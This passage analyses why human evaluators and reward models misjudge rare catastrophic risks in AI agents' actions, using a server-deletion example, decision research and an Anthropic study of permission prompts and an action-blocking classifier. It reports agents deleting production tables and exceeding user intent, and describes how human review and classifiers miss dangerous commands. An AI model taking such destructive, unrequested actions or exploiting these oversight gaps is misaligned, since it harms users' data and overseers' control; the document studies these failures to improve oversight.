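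An experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, has begun to compare ways of asking about unlikely events. Karger said some methods were producing more accurate estimates than others, but that only a few hundred people had taken part and the result might not hold up. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events. An evaluator judging an unfamiliar deletion command usually has less training than a superforecaster, and no table of past deaths to consult.

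## Judging actions that usually end well

An evaluator who has no estimate of a deletion's risk can still look at how it turned out. The transcript nearly always shows that the files are gone, the disk has more free space and nothing broke. All of this may be true and still give very little information about the risk of a rare harm.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a deletion has a 1-in-100,000 chance of destroying data that somebody needed. If the runs are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all end well is

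(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.99

If an action has a one in 100,000 risk of causing an accident, an evaluator who watches 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of seeing no accident. At a risk of one in a million, the chance is 99.9%, so the evaluator will almost certainly see the same thing in both cases.

A developer can also work backwards from a clean record to a limit on the risk. The usual method is to find the risk p at which n clean runs in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening, and to rule out anything higher:

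(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a catastrophe.

| Chance of data loss per run | Chance that 1,000 runs all end well | Clean runs needed to bound the risk at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
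| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3 million |

After 1,000 clean runs, the developer can say only that the risk is probably below 3 in 1,000. At a risk of 3 in 1,000, skipping the backup in the server example would lose a net average of 299 units per deletion.

An evaluator who read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need 625 working days to read 300,000. All of those runs will probably end without an accident only if the action is much safer than the limit of 1 in 100,000. If the true risk is one in a million, 300,000 runs have a 74% chance of ending without an accident, but at exactly 1 in 100,000 the chance is 5%. A single accident would raise the number of runs needed to about 474,000. The runs also have to resemble the agent's real work, since 300,000 deletions on servers that hold no unique data don't show how risky a deletion is on a server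 that does.

An accident is much stronger evidence about an action's risk than a clean run is. If an evaluator is trying to decide whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, a clean run is only 1.001 times as likely under the smaller risk, while an accident is 1,000 times as likely under the larger one. It would take about 6,900 clean runs to outweigh one accident.

Dividing the work among many people creates another problem, because each person's experience can misrepresent the risk even when the pooled record is about right. If 1,000 evaluators each watch 1,000 runs of the 1-in-100,000 deletion, about 990 of them will see no accident. The other ten or so will typically see one each, a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high.

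### Risks learned from experience

People who read a probability and people who learn it by watching outcomes often make opposite choices. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, note that people typically decide whether to back up a hard drive from experience, without a summary of the possible outcomes and their chances. In their other example, a parent may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, while a doctor knows the same figure and also remembers many vaccinated children who were fine.

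In one experiment, 100 students in Israel were tested on six choices between gambles. Half of the students read a description of each gamble's outcomes and probabilities. The rest saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked for free before making one choice for real money, at 2 cents a point.

One of the choices resembles the decision about the backup. Students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the description, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if rare outcomes had less influence on the students who clicked.

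The main reason is that the students drew so few outcomes. The median was 15 clicks per problem, or about seven on each button, and seven draws have a 48% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. In the problem about losses, 12 of the 25 students who clicked saw the large loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six (46%) gambled. That is not far above the 36% of students who gambled after reading the description, though the groups are too small for a precise comparison.

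The order of the draws also mattered. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into halves and found that the average payoffs in the later half correctly predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. A rare loss is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes a person has seen. An evaluator who saw one wiped database and has since read thousands of uneventful transcripts may give it little weight.

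These experiments used probabilities much larger than the ones in an agent's work. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything up to 20% as rare, and their smallest probability was 2.5%. But the effect of small samples gets stronger as outcomes become rarer, because fewer people see them.

Later research also found the gap, but a smaller one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was risky and the other certain, and it widened as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, one of the two measures showed almost no gap. The server example is closer to a choice between a risky option and a certain one if the evaluator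 thinks of a backup as perfectly safe.

People in these experiments typically drew 20 outcomes per problem. In 36% of cases, at least one possible outcome never appeared, and the frequencies people saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of cases. Wulff and colleagues concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference.

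Researchers disagree about what happens to the description-experience gap once people have seen a representative sample. Wulff and colleagues found that some gap persisted. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, reanalysed two datasets, ran three new experiments and found that the gap reversed after they controlled for sampling biases. This dispute matters to a developer who plans to show evaluators a representative set of outcomes, including accidents. It matters much less for ordinary feedback, where evaluators have seen no accidents and both sides expect them to underweight the risk.

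The few evaluators who do see a disaster may instead judge the action too harshly. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reports seven experiments with a total of 841 people in a simulated world where disasters struck some regions. A single large disaster drove people out of the affected region more strongly than repeated small ones did, although the overall risk was the same. Yet some participants kept returning to danger even after they had enough experience and information to avoid it. Two equally careful evaluators could therefore judge the same deletion differently, depending on which transcripts they saw and how they react to bad news.

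### When the result colours the decision

People let the result affect their judgment of a decision even when they know the probabilities and the result gives them no further information about the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, called this outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias, in which knowing the result makes people think it was more likely all along.

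In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead with the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

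Every student rated both versions, with other cases in between, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, across seven pairs of cases, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the ratings of those seven showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

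The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the stated odds. On a scale from −30 to 30, the average rating for choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 was 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost.

The students also took into account what would have happened otherwise. They rated a man who took the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. This is a problem when evaluators compare an agent that makes a backup with one that doesn't. The backup nearly always turns out to be unnecessary, so an evaluator comparing the transcripts usually sees that both agents left the server in the same good state and that the one that made a backup took ten minutes longer.

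The result from twenty students has held up in a larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their plan in advance and gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was wider when a physician had made the decision (1.81 against 0.45) than when the patient had (1.76 against 0.90). No group rated the decision without knowing the result, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

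Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 people said it definitely or probably should not. Those 44 still showed the bias, with averages of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. A developer can't rely on an instruction to ignore outcomes if people who already agree with the instruction fail to follow it.

Judging by results is sometimes sensible, as Baron and Hershey acknowledge. Most evaluators of agents don't know what the agent knew, or how risky the command was, so for them a wiped database is good evidence that something was wrong with the decision. But the clean-run arithmetic shows that an accident is much stronger evidence about a decision than a clean run is. Blaming an agent after an accident is often reasonable, because accidents are much more common with reckless actions than with careful ones. Almost all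 of the feedback, however, comes from clean runs, which hardly justify praise because reckless actions nearly always end well too.

### Near misses that pass for successes

Developers can sometimes detect a risk from runs that end well. Suppose a deletion destroys data only if the agent picks the wrong folder, which happens once in 1,000 runs, and nobody has another copy of the contents, which is true 1 time in 100. The risk of losing data is then 1 in 100,000 per run. But for every loss, there will be about 99 runs in which the agent deletes the wrong folder and a spare copy exists. A developer who checks for wrong folders would need only about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one, compared with about 300,000 runs to find a loss.

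Evaluators would have to notice near misses, in which chance helped to prevent a failure, and count them against the agent. Research on managers suggests that people often treat near misses like successes instead. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, and significantly higher in both cases than after a failure.

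Dillon and Tinsley's summary in *Management Insights* (2008) connects the result to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Foam debris had regularly struck shuttles during ascent, and NASA engineers and managers seemed to worry about it less with each mission that returned safely. The summary argues that those missions were near misses and that NASA could have used them to collect data on the danger. In the experiments, people also thought a manager deserved promotion more after a near miss than after a failure that followed from the same decisions.

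In further studies, people who had information about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. In one of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures and added a paragraph about near misses for one group.

Surviving a hazard several times is some evidence that the hazard is mild, which could reasonably make people feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the statistical probability of failure. If they are right, an evaluator could know the correct probability that a deletion will go wrong and still become more relaxed about it after a few lucky escapes. Giving evaluators the probability would then be only a partial remedy, and people also handle stated probabilities badly for other reasons.

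An agent's near misses are also harder to see than a strike on a spacecraft. When the two agents in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* deleted production tables that turned out to be temporary, the organisation recorded no security incident. In a transcript, deleting a folder that somebody happened to have copied the day before looks the same as deleting one that nobody needed. To tell the lucky deletion from a careful one, the evaluator has to know about the copy and ask whether the agent knew about it.

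### Approving one prompt after another

Evaluators sometimes judge an action before it happens. Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command, so the user doesn't yet know the outcome, which should prevent outcome bias. But the user also sees a long series of harmless requests, and each approval leads to nothing bad.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

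Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that it let through. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

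Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only six of the 116 it missed (5%), so 110 commands got past both. Adding a human reviewer working at this pace to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% given in its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. By contrast, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for their approval.

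This suggests that people do examine an agent's proposals when there is something to discuss. However, someone may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they see a danger. Plans are also easier to read than commands and come up less often. The 39% is evidence that users are willing to push back, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

Many users avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nobody approves the actions in such a session, even if a log shows that the user didn't object.

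### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that it would become the default. The company also sells models designed to work for hours without interruption, which gives it a reason to show that manual review works badly. The gap of 75 percentage points is too large for a small bias to explain, but the choice of commands could have favoured the classifier. If the dangerous commands came from the same categories that the classifier is instructed to block, it had a list of what to look for that the testers lacked.

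A classifier that blocked every action would have scored 100%, so false alarms matter too. In the earlier post, Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work. In a harder test from the same post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic warned that relying on the classifier could be worse than carefully reviewing every action.

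The test environment may have made the testers look worse than they are. They had less to lose than developers working on their own projects because none of the code was theirs, and a tester who assumed that the whole environment was disposable could reasonably have approved a command that wiped it. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. The artificial setting is less of a weakness for feedback used in training, because a contractor who labels an agent's actions is also paid to work on a stranger's files.

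Each tester saw only one planted command. This makes the experiment realistic, because frequent dangerous commands would have made testers more cautious, but it yields only one yes-or-no answer per tester. The overall figure of 13.6% is still fairly precise, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. People who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so unless the planted command appeared at random times, the later group may have contained more hasty testers. In that case, fatigue would explain only part of the fall.

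Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

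### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have found a similar effect in people looking for rare objects in pictures. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained a tool, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

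Experts can also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to the normal workload of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

One explanation is that people who rarely find a target need stronger evidence before they report one, and give up searching sooner. This is partly reasonable, because an ambiguous shadow is less likely to be cancer when cancer is rare. Another is that they press "no" out of habit. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in a more complex search, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A button to undo an approval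 would therefore help with slips, but probably not with commands that the evaluator did not read carefully.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands, far more than people missed in either search task. The most likely reason is that nobody had told the testers to look for danger, whereas radiologists know they are looking for cancer. If so, clear instructions could greatly reduce the miss rate, though the search experiments suggest that people would still miss a substantial share of dangerous commands as long as these stayed rare. If one command in 100,000 were dangerous, an evaluator who reviewed 500 commands a day would see the first one after about 200 working days on average.

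A user who stops reading prompts may be making a sensible choice. Suppose one command in a million would destroy the database and lose a million minutes of work. Perfect review would save an average of one minute per prompt. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands saves about eight seconds per prompt, and one who catches 5% saves three. If reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, both reviewers spend more time than they save. The calculation changes when a developer trains an agent on the approvals, because a mistaken approval can then affect every server the agent works on.

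### What an approval is worth

The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much an approval says about safety. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, that evaluators approve 97% of the safe ones, and that they approve dangerous ones as often as Anthropic's testers did. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the share of approved commands that are dangerous:

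(0.001 × 0.864) / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) ≈ 0.00089

This is about 1 in 1,120, hardly different from the 1 in 1,000 before anyone looked.

| Evidence about a command | Share of dangerous commands that pass | Chance that a command that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| A tester approves it | 86.4% | 1 in 1,120 |
| A tester approves it early in a session | 83% | 1 in 1,170 |
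| A tester approves it after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 1 in 1,020 |
| The classifier lets it through | 11% | 1 in 9,000 |

The last row assumes that the classifier blocks 0.4% of safe commands, as in the earlier test. The figures combine different groups of people and different versions of the software, so only their rough size is meaningful. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous commands, as it did with the 52 real cases, the last figure would be about 1 in 5,900.

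A rejection is more informative than an approval, but under the same assumptions, only about 1 rejected command in 220 is dangerous. People reject the rest for being unnecessary, slow, or not what they had in mind. A developer who treated every rejection as a sign of danger would mostly teach the agent about users' other preferences.

More approvals help only if evaluators make independent mistakes. Lowering the risk from 1 in 1,000 to the break-even level of 1 in 100,000 would take approvals from about 40 people who each had an independent chance of noticing the danger. But real evaluators tend to overlook the same things. For example, if a command is dangerous because a folder has a misleading name, later evaluators will probably trust the name as readily as the first.

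All of these figures describe commands that any careful reader could see were dangerous. The deletion on the server is harder to judge because careful reading doesn't reveal the risk. Evaluators who see only the command will approve it equally often whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, so their approval doesn't show which risk the agent took.

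## What a reward model learns from distorted judgments

An evaluator may approve a risky deletion because losing the data seems tolerable or because the loss seems very unlikely, and the approval alone doesn't show which. The standard fitting procedure assumes that evaluators perceive probabilities correctly and choose by expected utility, so any mistake they make about probability becomes an error in the reward model's estimate of how much they value the data.

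### The loss implied by a switching point

Varying a stated risk until the evaluator switches between deleting at once and making a backup reveals the size of the loss, provided the evaluator chooses by expected utility. With a gain of 1 unit from skipping the backup,

inferred loss = 1 / (probability at which the evaluator switches)

For an accurate evaluator, this gives the correct 100,000 units. Two other evaluators also value the database at 100,000 units but misjudge small probabilities. The first ignores every risk below 1 in 10,000 and weighs larger risks correctly, so this person switches at 1 in 10,000 and the inferred loss is 10,000 units, a tenth of the true value. The second follows Prelec's weighting function with γ = 0.61, switches at about 1 in 7 × 10²³, and so appears to value the database at about 7 × 10²³ units.

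The table shows what agents trained on these two figures would do if they knew the true probabilities.

| True chance of loss | True value of skipping the backup | Agent with a loss of 10,000 | Agent with a loss of 7 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −99 | Makes the backup, correctly | Makes the backup, correctly |
| 1 in 20,000 | −4 | Skips it and loses 4 units | Makes the backup, correctly |
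| 1 in 1,000,000 | +0.9 | Skips it, correctly | Makes the backup and loses 0.9 units |

The first agent goes wrong only when the chance that a deletion destroys a database is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, but a million deletions at 1 in 20,000 would destroy about 50 databases. The second agent only wastes time as long as backups are perfectly safe. If backups can fail, cutting the risk from two in a trillion to one in a trillion is worth 7 × 10¹¹ units to this agent, or about 13 million years of work, so it would keep making backups and never delete anything.

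Each agent reproduces its evaluator's switching point exactly, so a developer who tests only ten-minute savings will see nothing wrong. The problem appears when the gain changes. The implied loss is the gain divided by the switching probability, and the same evaluator can imply quite different losses for the same database at different gains.

| Gain from skipping the backup | Correct switching point | Loss inferred from the evaluator who ignores small risks | Loss inferred from the evaluator who follows Prelec's function |
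|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 7 × 10²³ |
| 100 units | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 10,000 units | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 506,000 |

An agent that learned the 10,000-unit loss from small jobs would accept any risk below 1 in 100 to gain 100 units, while its evaluator would refuse any risk above 1 in 1,000. At a risk of 1 in 200, the agent would skip the backup, for an average net loss of 400 units.

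This instability is also a useful warning, because if the inferred loss changes with the gain, evaluators aren't choosing by expected utility. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that a person's demonstrations of a task in one environment only partly reveal their attitude to risk, and that demonstrations in several environments reduce the ambiguity.

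### Differences that evaluators overlook

So far the evaluators have at least heard the probability. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models comparisons in which people may not notice what matters:

log-odds of choosing an option = η + β × (true difference in reward)

Here β measures how much attention the rater gives the difference, and η is a default bias towards one option, such as one in a familiar format. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where β = 1 and η = 0.

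At a risk of 1 in 1,000, making the backup is better by 99 units. If β is 0.01 and there is no default pull, the log-odds are 0.99 and about 73% of evaluators choose the backup. Fully attentive evaluators would split the same way over a difference of 0.99 units, so the fitted reward will show a difference of 0.99 instead of 99. Xing proves that no method of analysis can separate reward from attention using choice frequencies alone. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.99 more precise.

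If evaluators' attention varies between comparisons, the reward model can even rank the options in the wrong order. For example, evaluators might make 100 comparisons of each pair among three courses of action: a careful clean-up with a backup, a hasty one without a backup, and a botched one that leaves the server full of junk. The careful clean-up is best, but its transcript is long and evaluators lose track of what happened.

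| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Careful against hasty | 52 to 48 |
| Careful against botched | 65 to 35 |
| Hasty against botched | 90 to 10 |

The majority is right about every pair. But when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins, so it ranks the hasty clean-up, with 138 wins, above the careful one, with 117. Xing calls this a projection reversal and gives his own three-option example.

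Real data may show something like uneven attention. In human votes between language models on the website Chatbot Arena, Xing found more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would produce. No single set of scores can reproduce a circle. The votes are consistent with the theory, but people could also vote in circles for other reasons, such as judging different pairs on different qualities.

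### Fitting the distortion along with the reward

If evaluators distort probabilities in a regular way, a developer could estimate the distortion and the reward together. Some evidence suggests that modeling the distortion describes people's choices better than ignoring it. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow traffic light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, while stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most people chose to stop.

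Kwon and colleagues fitted two models to these choices. One assumed that people usually pick the option with the higher expected reward. The other, based on prospect theory, allowed for distorted probabilities and values. The two models fitted about equally well when the light turned red 95% of the time, but the prospect-theory model fitted much better at 5%. However, the sample was small, the choices were hypothetical, and the prospect-theory model had more parameters to adjust.

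Because the researchers already knew the rewards, they could see that the expected-reward model failed. With those rewards fixed, if most people choose the worse option, the model can do no better than predict an even split. A developer who is trying to learn the rewards would not see this failure, because the model can always be fitted to the cautious drivers' choices by raising the estimated cost of the ticket.

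Tung and colleagues tested what this does to a learned reward. Their simulated robot chooses one of seven actions as it moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. For each action in each scene, they ran the simulation 50 times and recorded how close the robot came to people, how far it made them deviate, how much progress it made, how smooth its path was and how many collisions it had. The true reward was a fixed weighted sum of these five measures, and the task was to recover the weights from comparisons.

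The comparisons came from three kinds of simulated evaluator. One chose by expected utility. The other two distorted probabilities with Prelec's function and weighted losses more heavily than gains, by a factor of 2.25 in one case and 3 in the other. Tung and colleagues trained one learner that assumed expected utility and another that also estimated the distortions. They measured regret, which is how much worse the learned model's choice is than the simulated evaluator's choice in scenes not used for training.

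With the distorting evaluators, the regret of the learner that modelled distortions fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With the undistorted evaluator, the expected-utility learner did better, because the other learner had to estimate extra parameters from the same data. A developer should therefore model distortion only when evaluators distort probabilities.

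The successful learner had a great advantage because it assumed exactly the type of distortion that the researchers built into the simulated evaluators. No human subjects took part, and the judgments of a real group may not fit a single curve.

The simulation also can't represent rare disasters. With 50 runs per action, the smallest probability above zero it can estimate is 1 in 50, or 2%. A collision with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of never appearing in the 50 runs, and the simulation then gives it a probability of zero. If the collision does appear, its estimated probability is at least 2%, which is at least 20 times the true value. The choice of weighting function also makes little difference at 2%. With a parameter of 0.69, Prelec's function gives a weight of 7.7% and Tversky and Kahneman's gives 6.2%, whereas at one in a million the two functions differ greatly.

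Low regret in this experiment also means agreeing with the evaluator, including about how much to fear a collision. A developer who considers the extra fear a mistake would want to combine the recovered weights with undistorted probabilities. That is a sensible use of the method, but it requires the learner to separate the evaluator's values from the distortion correctly, which is harder than matching the evaluator's choices.

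### Misperceived dangers in an unchanging world

More data would solve the problem if evaluators' errors were random. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that some errors survive any amount of experience. People usually blame a rare disaster on a world that changed unexpectedly. Lee and colleagues define a kind of disaster that can happen in a world that never changes, because people misperceive both its value and its likelihood. An event belongs to this kind if it meets two conditions:

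- The person sees the harm as less bad than it is, by more than some large amount C.
- The event has a small chance of happening, below some limit ε, but the person treats it as impossible.

An evaluator who estimates the harm from losing the database at 10,000 units, and who rounds the probability of losing it to zero, meets both conditions if C is below 90,000. The definition excludes someone who knows the full harm but rounds the probability to zero, although this person would make the same choices, because perceived severity has no effect once the perceived probability is zero.

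Their main theorem separates two gaps. The first is between a person's current estimate of a course of action and what the same person would conclude after unlimited experience. This gap shrinks to zero. The second is between that conclusion and the truth, and under certain conditions it is at least a constant multiple of

((M − m) × ε_min − m × ε) × (M − m) × C / M²

Here M is the largest possible loss, m is the size of loss at which the misperception reaches C, and ε_min is the smallest probability of any such event. The formula doesn't depend on the amount of experience, so a billion comparisons from evaluators who ignore risks below 1 in 10,000 would give a developer a very precise estimate of the wrong loss.

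Since ε_min can't exceed ε, the first bracket is positive only if m is less than half of M. This limits the theorem to cases where people misperceive more than the worst half of the range of losses. A gap in value also doesn't always change a decision. For example, an evaluator who underestimates a loss tenfold still chooses correctly when the risk is 1 in 1,000.

Another of their theorems shows that when there is only one decision to make, a person with distorted perception chooses the same action as a person who sees the world accurately. A comparison between two commands looks like a single decision, so if the theorem applied, the distortion would not change which command a person prefers.

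The proof doesn't cover actions with rare catastrophic outcomes, because it assumes that each action has a fixed reward, with no probabilities involved. Under that assumption, distortion changes how large the rewards seem but never their order, so the best action still ranks first. In the server example, every evaluator can agree that a quick clean-up is better than a slow one and that both are better than a wiped database. But to decide whether the backup is worth making, they have to weigh a small chance of a wiped database against a slightly quicker clean-up the rest of the time, and they can't do that from the ranking of outcomes alone.

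Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with insurance that costs 15 and covers a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 10. Everyone ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but prospect theory predicts that most people will buy the insurance, even though it costs more than it saves on average. They describe this as a two-step process, the decision and then the outcome, and prove that with two steps and three possible states, distorted probabilities can change the best action even if the person perceives every reward correctly. Deleting files on the server has the same structure.

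They offer a second reassuring result for worlds with only two states, such as an intact database and a wiped one. The proof leaves out any difference in the actions' immediate rewards, so it covers a choice between two equally fast commands, where the safer one is better under any sensible weighting, but not a choice between a faster command and a safer one.

### How accurate the model of the evaluator has to be

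To correct for distorted probabilities, a developer needs to know how large the distortion is. Suppose an evaluator follows Prelec's function with γ = 0.61 and switches at a probability of 1 in 7 × 10²³. The loss the developer infers then depends on the γ they assume in the correction.

| Assumed γ | Inferred loss (true value 100,000) |
|---|---|
| 0.57 | 18,000 |
| 0.61 | 100,000 |
| 0.65 | 740,000 |
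| 0.69 | 7.7 million |
| 1 (no distortion) | 7 × 10²³ |

An error of 0.04 in γ changes the inferred loss by a factor of five to seven, and published estimates of γ differ by much more than 0.04. The wrong correction can also give a worse estimate than no correction. If the developer applies γ = 0.61 to the evaluator who ignores risks below 1 in 10,000, the inferred loss is 48 units, compared with 10,000 uncorrected.

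In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask when a small error in the model of a person causes a large error in the inferred reward. They study learning from demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and a program infers what the person wanted.

Hong and colleagues' first result is discouraging. When actions vary continuously, then for any dataset, any model of the person and any allowed error, however small, there could be a real person whose behavior fits the model within that error but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. Their proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except in tiny regions around the actions in the data. They reasonably consider such a person unlikely, since a human bias would have to match the dataset by coincidence.

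Their second result gives conditions under which the error stays bounded:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

One condition is that a single reward explains the behaviour best. The other, strong log-concavity, is roughly that the fit gets worse at some minimum rate, c, as the assumed reward moves away from the best one. The error in the model is a KL divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. It becomes large if people sometimes do things to which the model gives almost no probability.

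Their experiments support the optimistic result. They simulated several biases in grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and then collected landings from ten people. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved closer to the people's behaviour. But the unknown quantity in the game was the position of the landing pad, which affects every move a player makes, whereas the loss from a one-in-a-million accident hardly affects any choice.

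On the server, changing the loss by 1 unit changes an action's expected utility by only p units, so comparisons at a risk of p give a c of at most p²/4. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, 2/c is at least 80 billion. That value is less alarming given how large the loss itself is. If 57% of evaluators choose the quick deletion at the break-even point, where the model predicts 50%, the inferred loss is 72,000 instead of 100,000.

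Small slips distort the inferred loss far more away from the break-even point. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, ideal evaluators would essentially never skip the backup. If 1% of them skip it by accident and the model doesn't account for slips, the inferred loss falls to about 5,600. The theorem still holds because the KL divergence is large, at about 0.93. To the developer, though, the model would appear to predict 99 out of 100 choices correctly.

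Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues do not make clear when log-concavity holds, and that several rewards usually explain the same behaviour equally well. They also reject Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because two sets of rewards can be numerically close and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. Using a measure based on those rankings, they prove that for a very wide class of models of human behaviour, an arbitrarily small mistake about the probabilities of outcomes can lead to a very large error in the reward.

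Suppose a deletion would tidy a server but might wipe the database. One person doesn't care what happens to the server, while another gives a tidy server +1 and a wiped database −999,999. If the risk of a wipe is one in a million, the second person's expected utility for the deletion is zero, so both people are indifferent between deleting and doing nothing. If the risk is two in a million, the second person expects to lose 1 unit. A developer who is slightly wrong about the probability can therefore mistake someone with very strong views for someone with none. With larger rewards, a smaller mistake would be enough.

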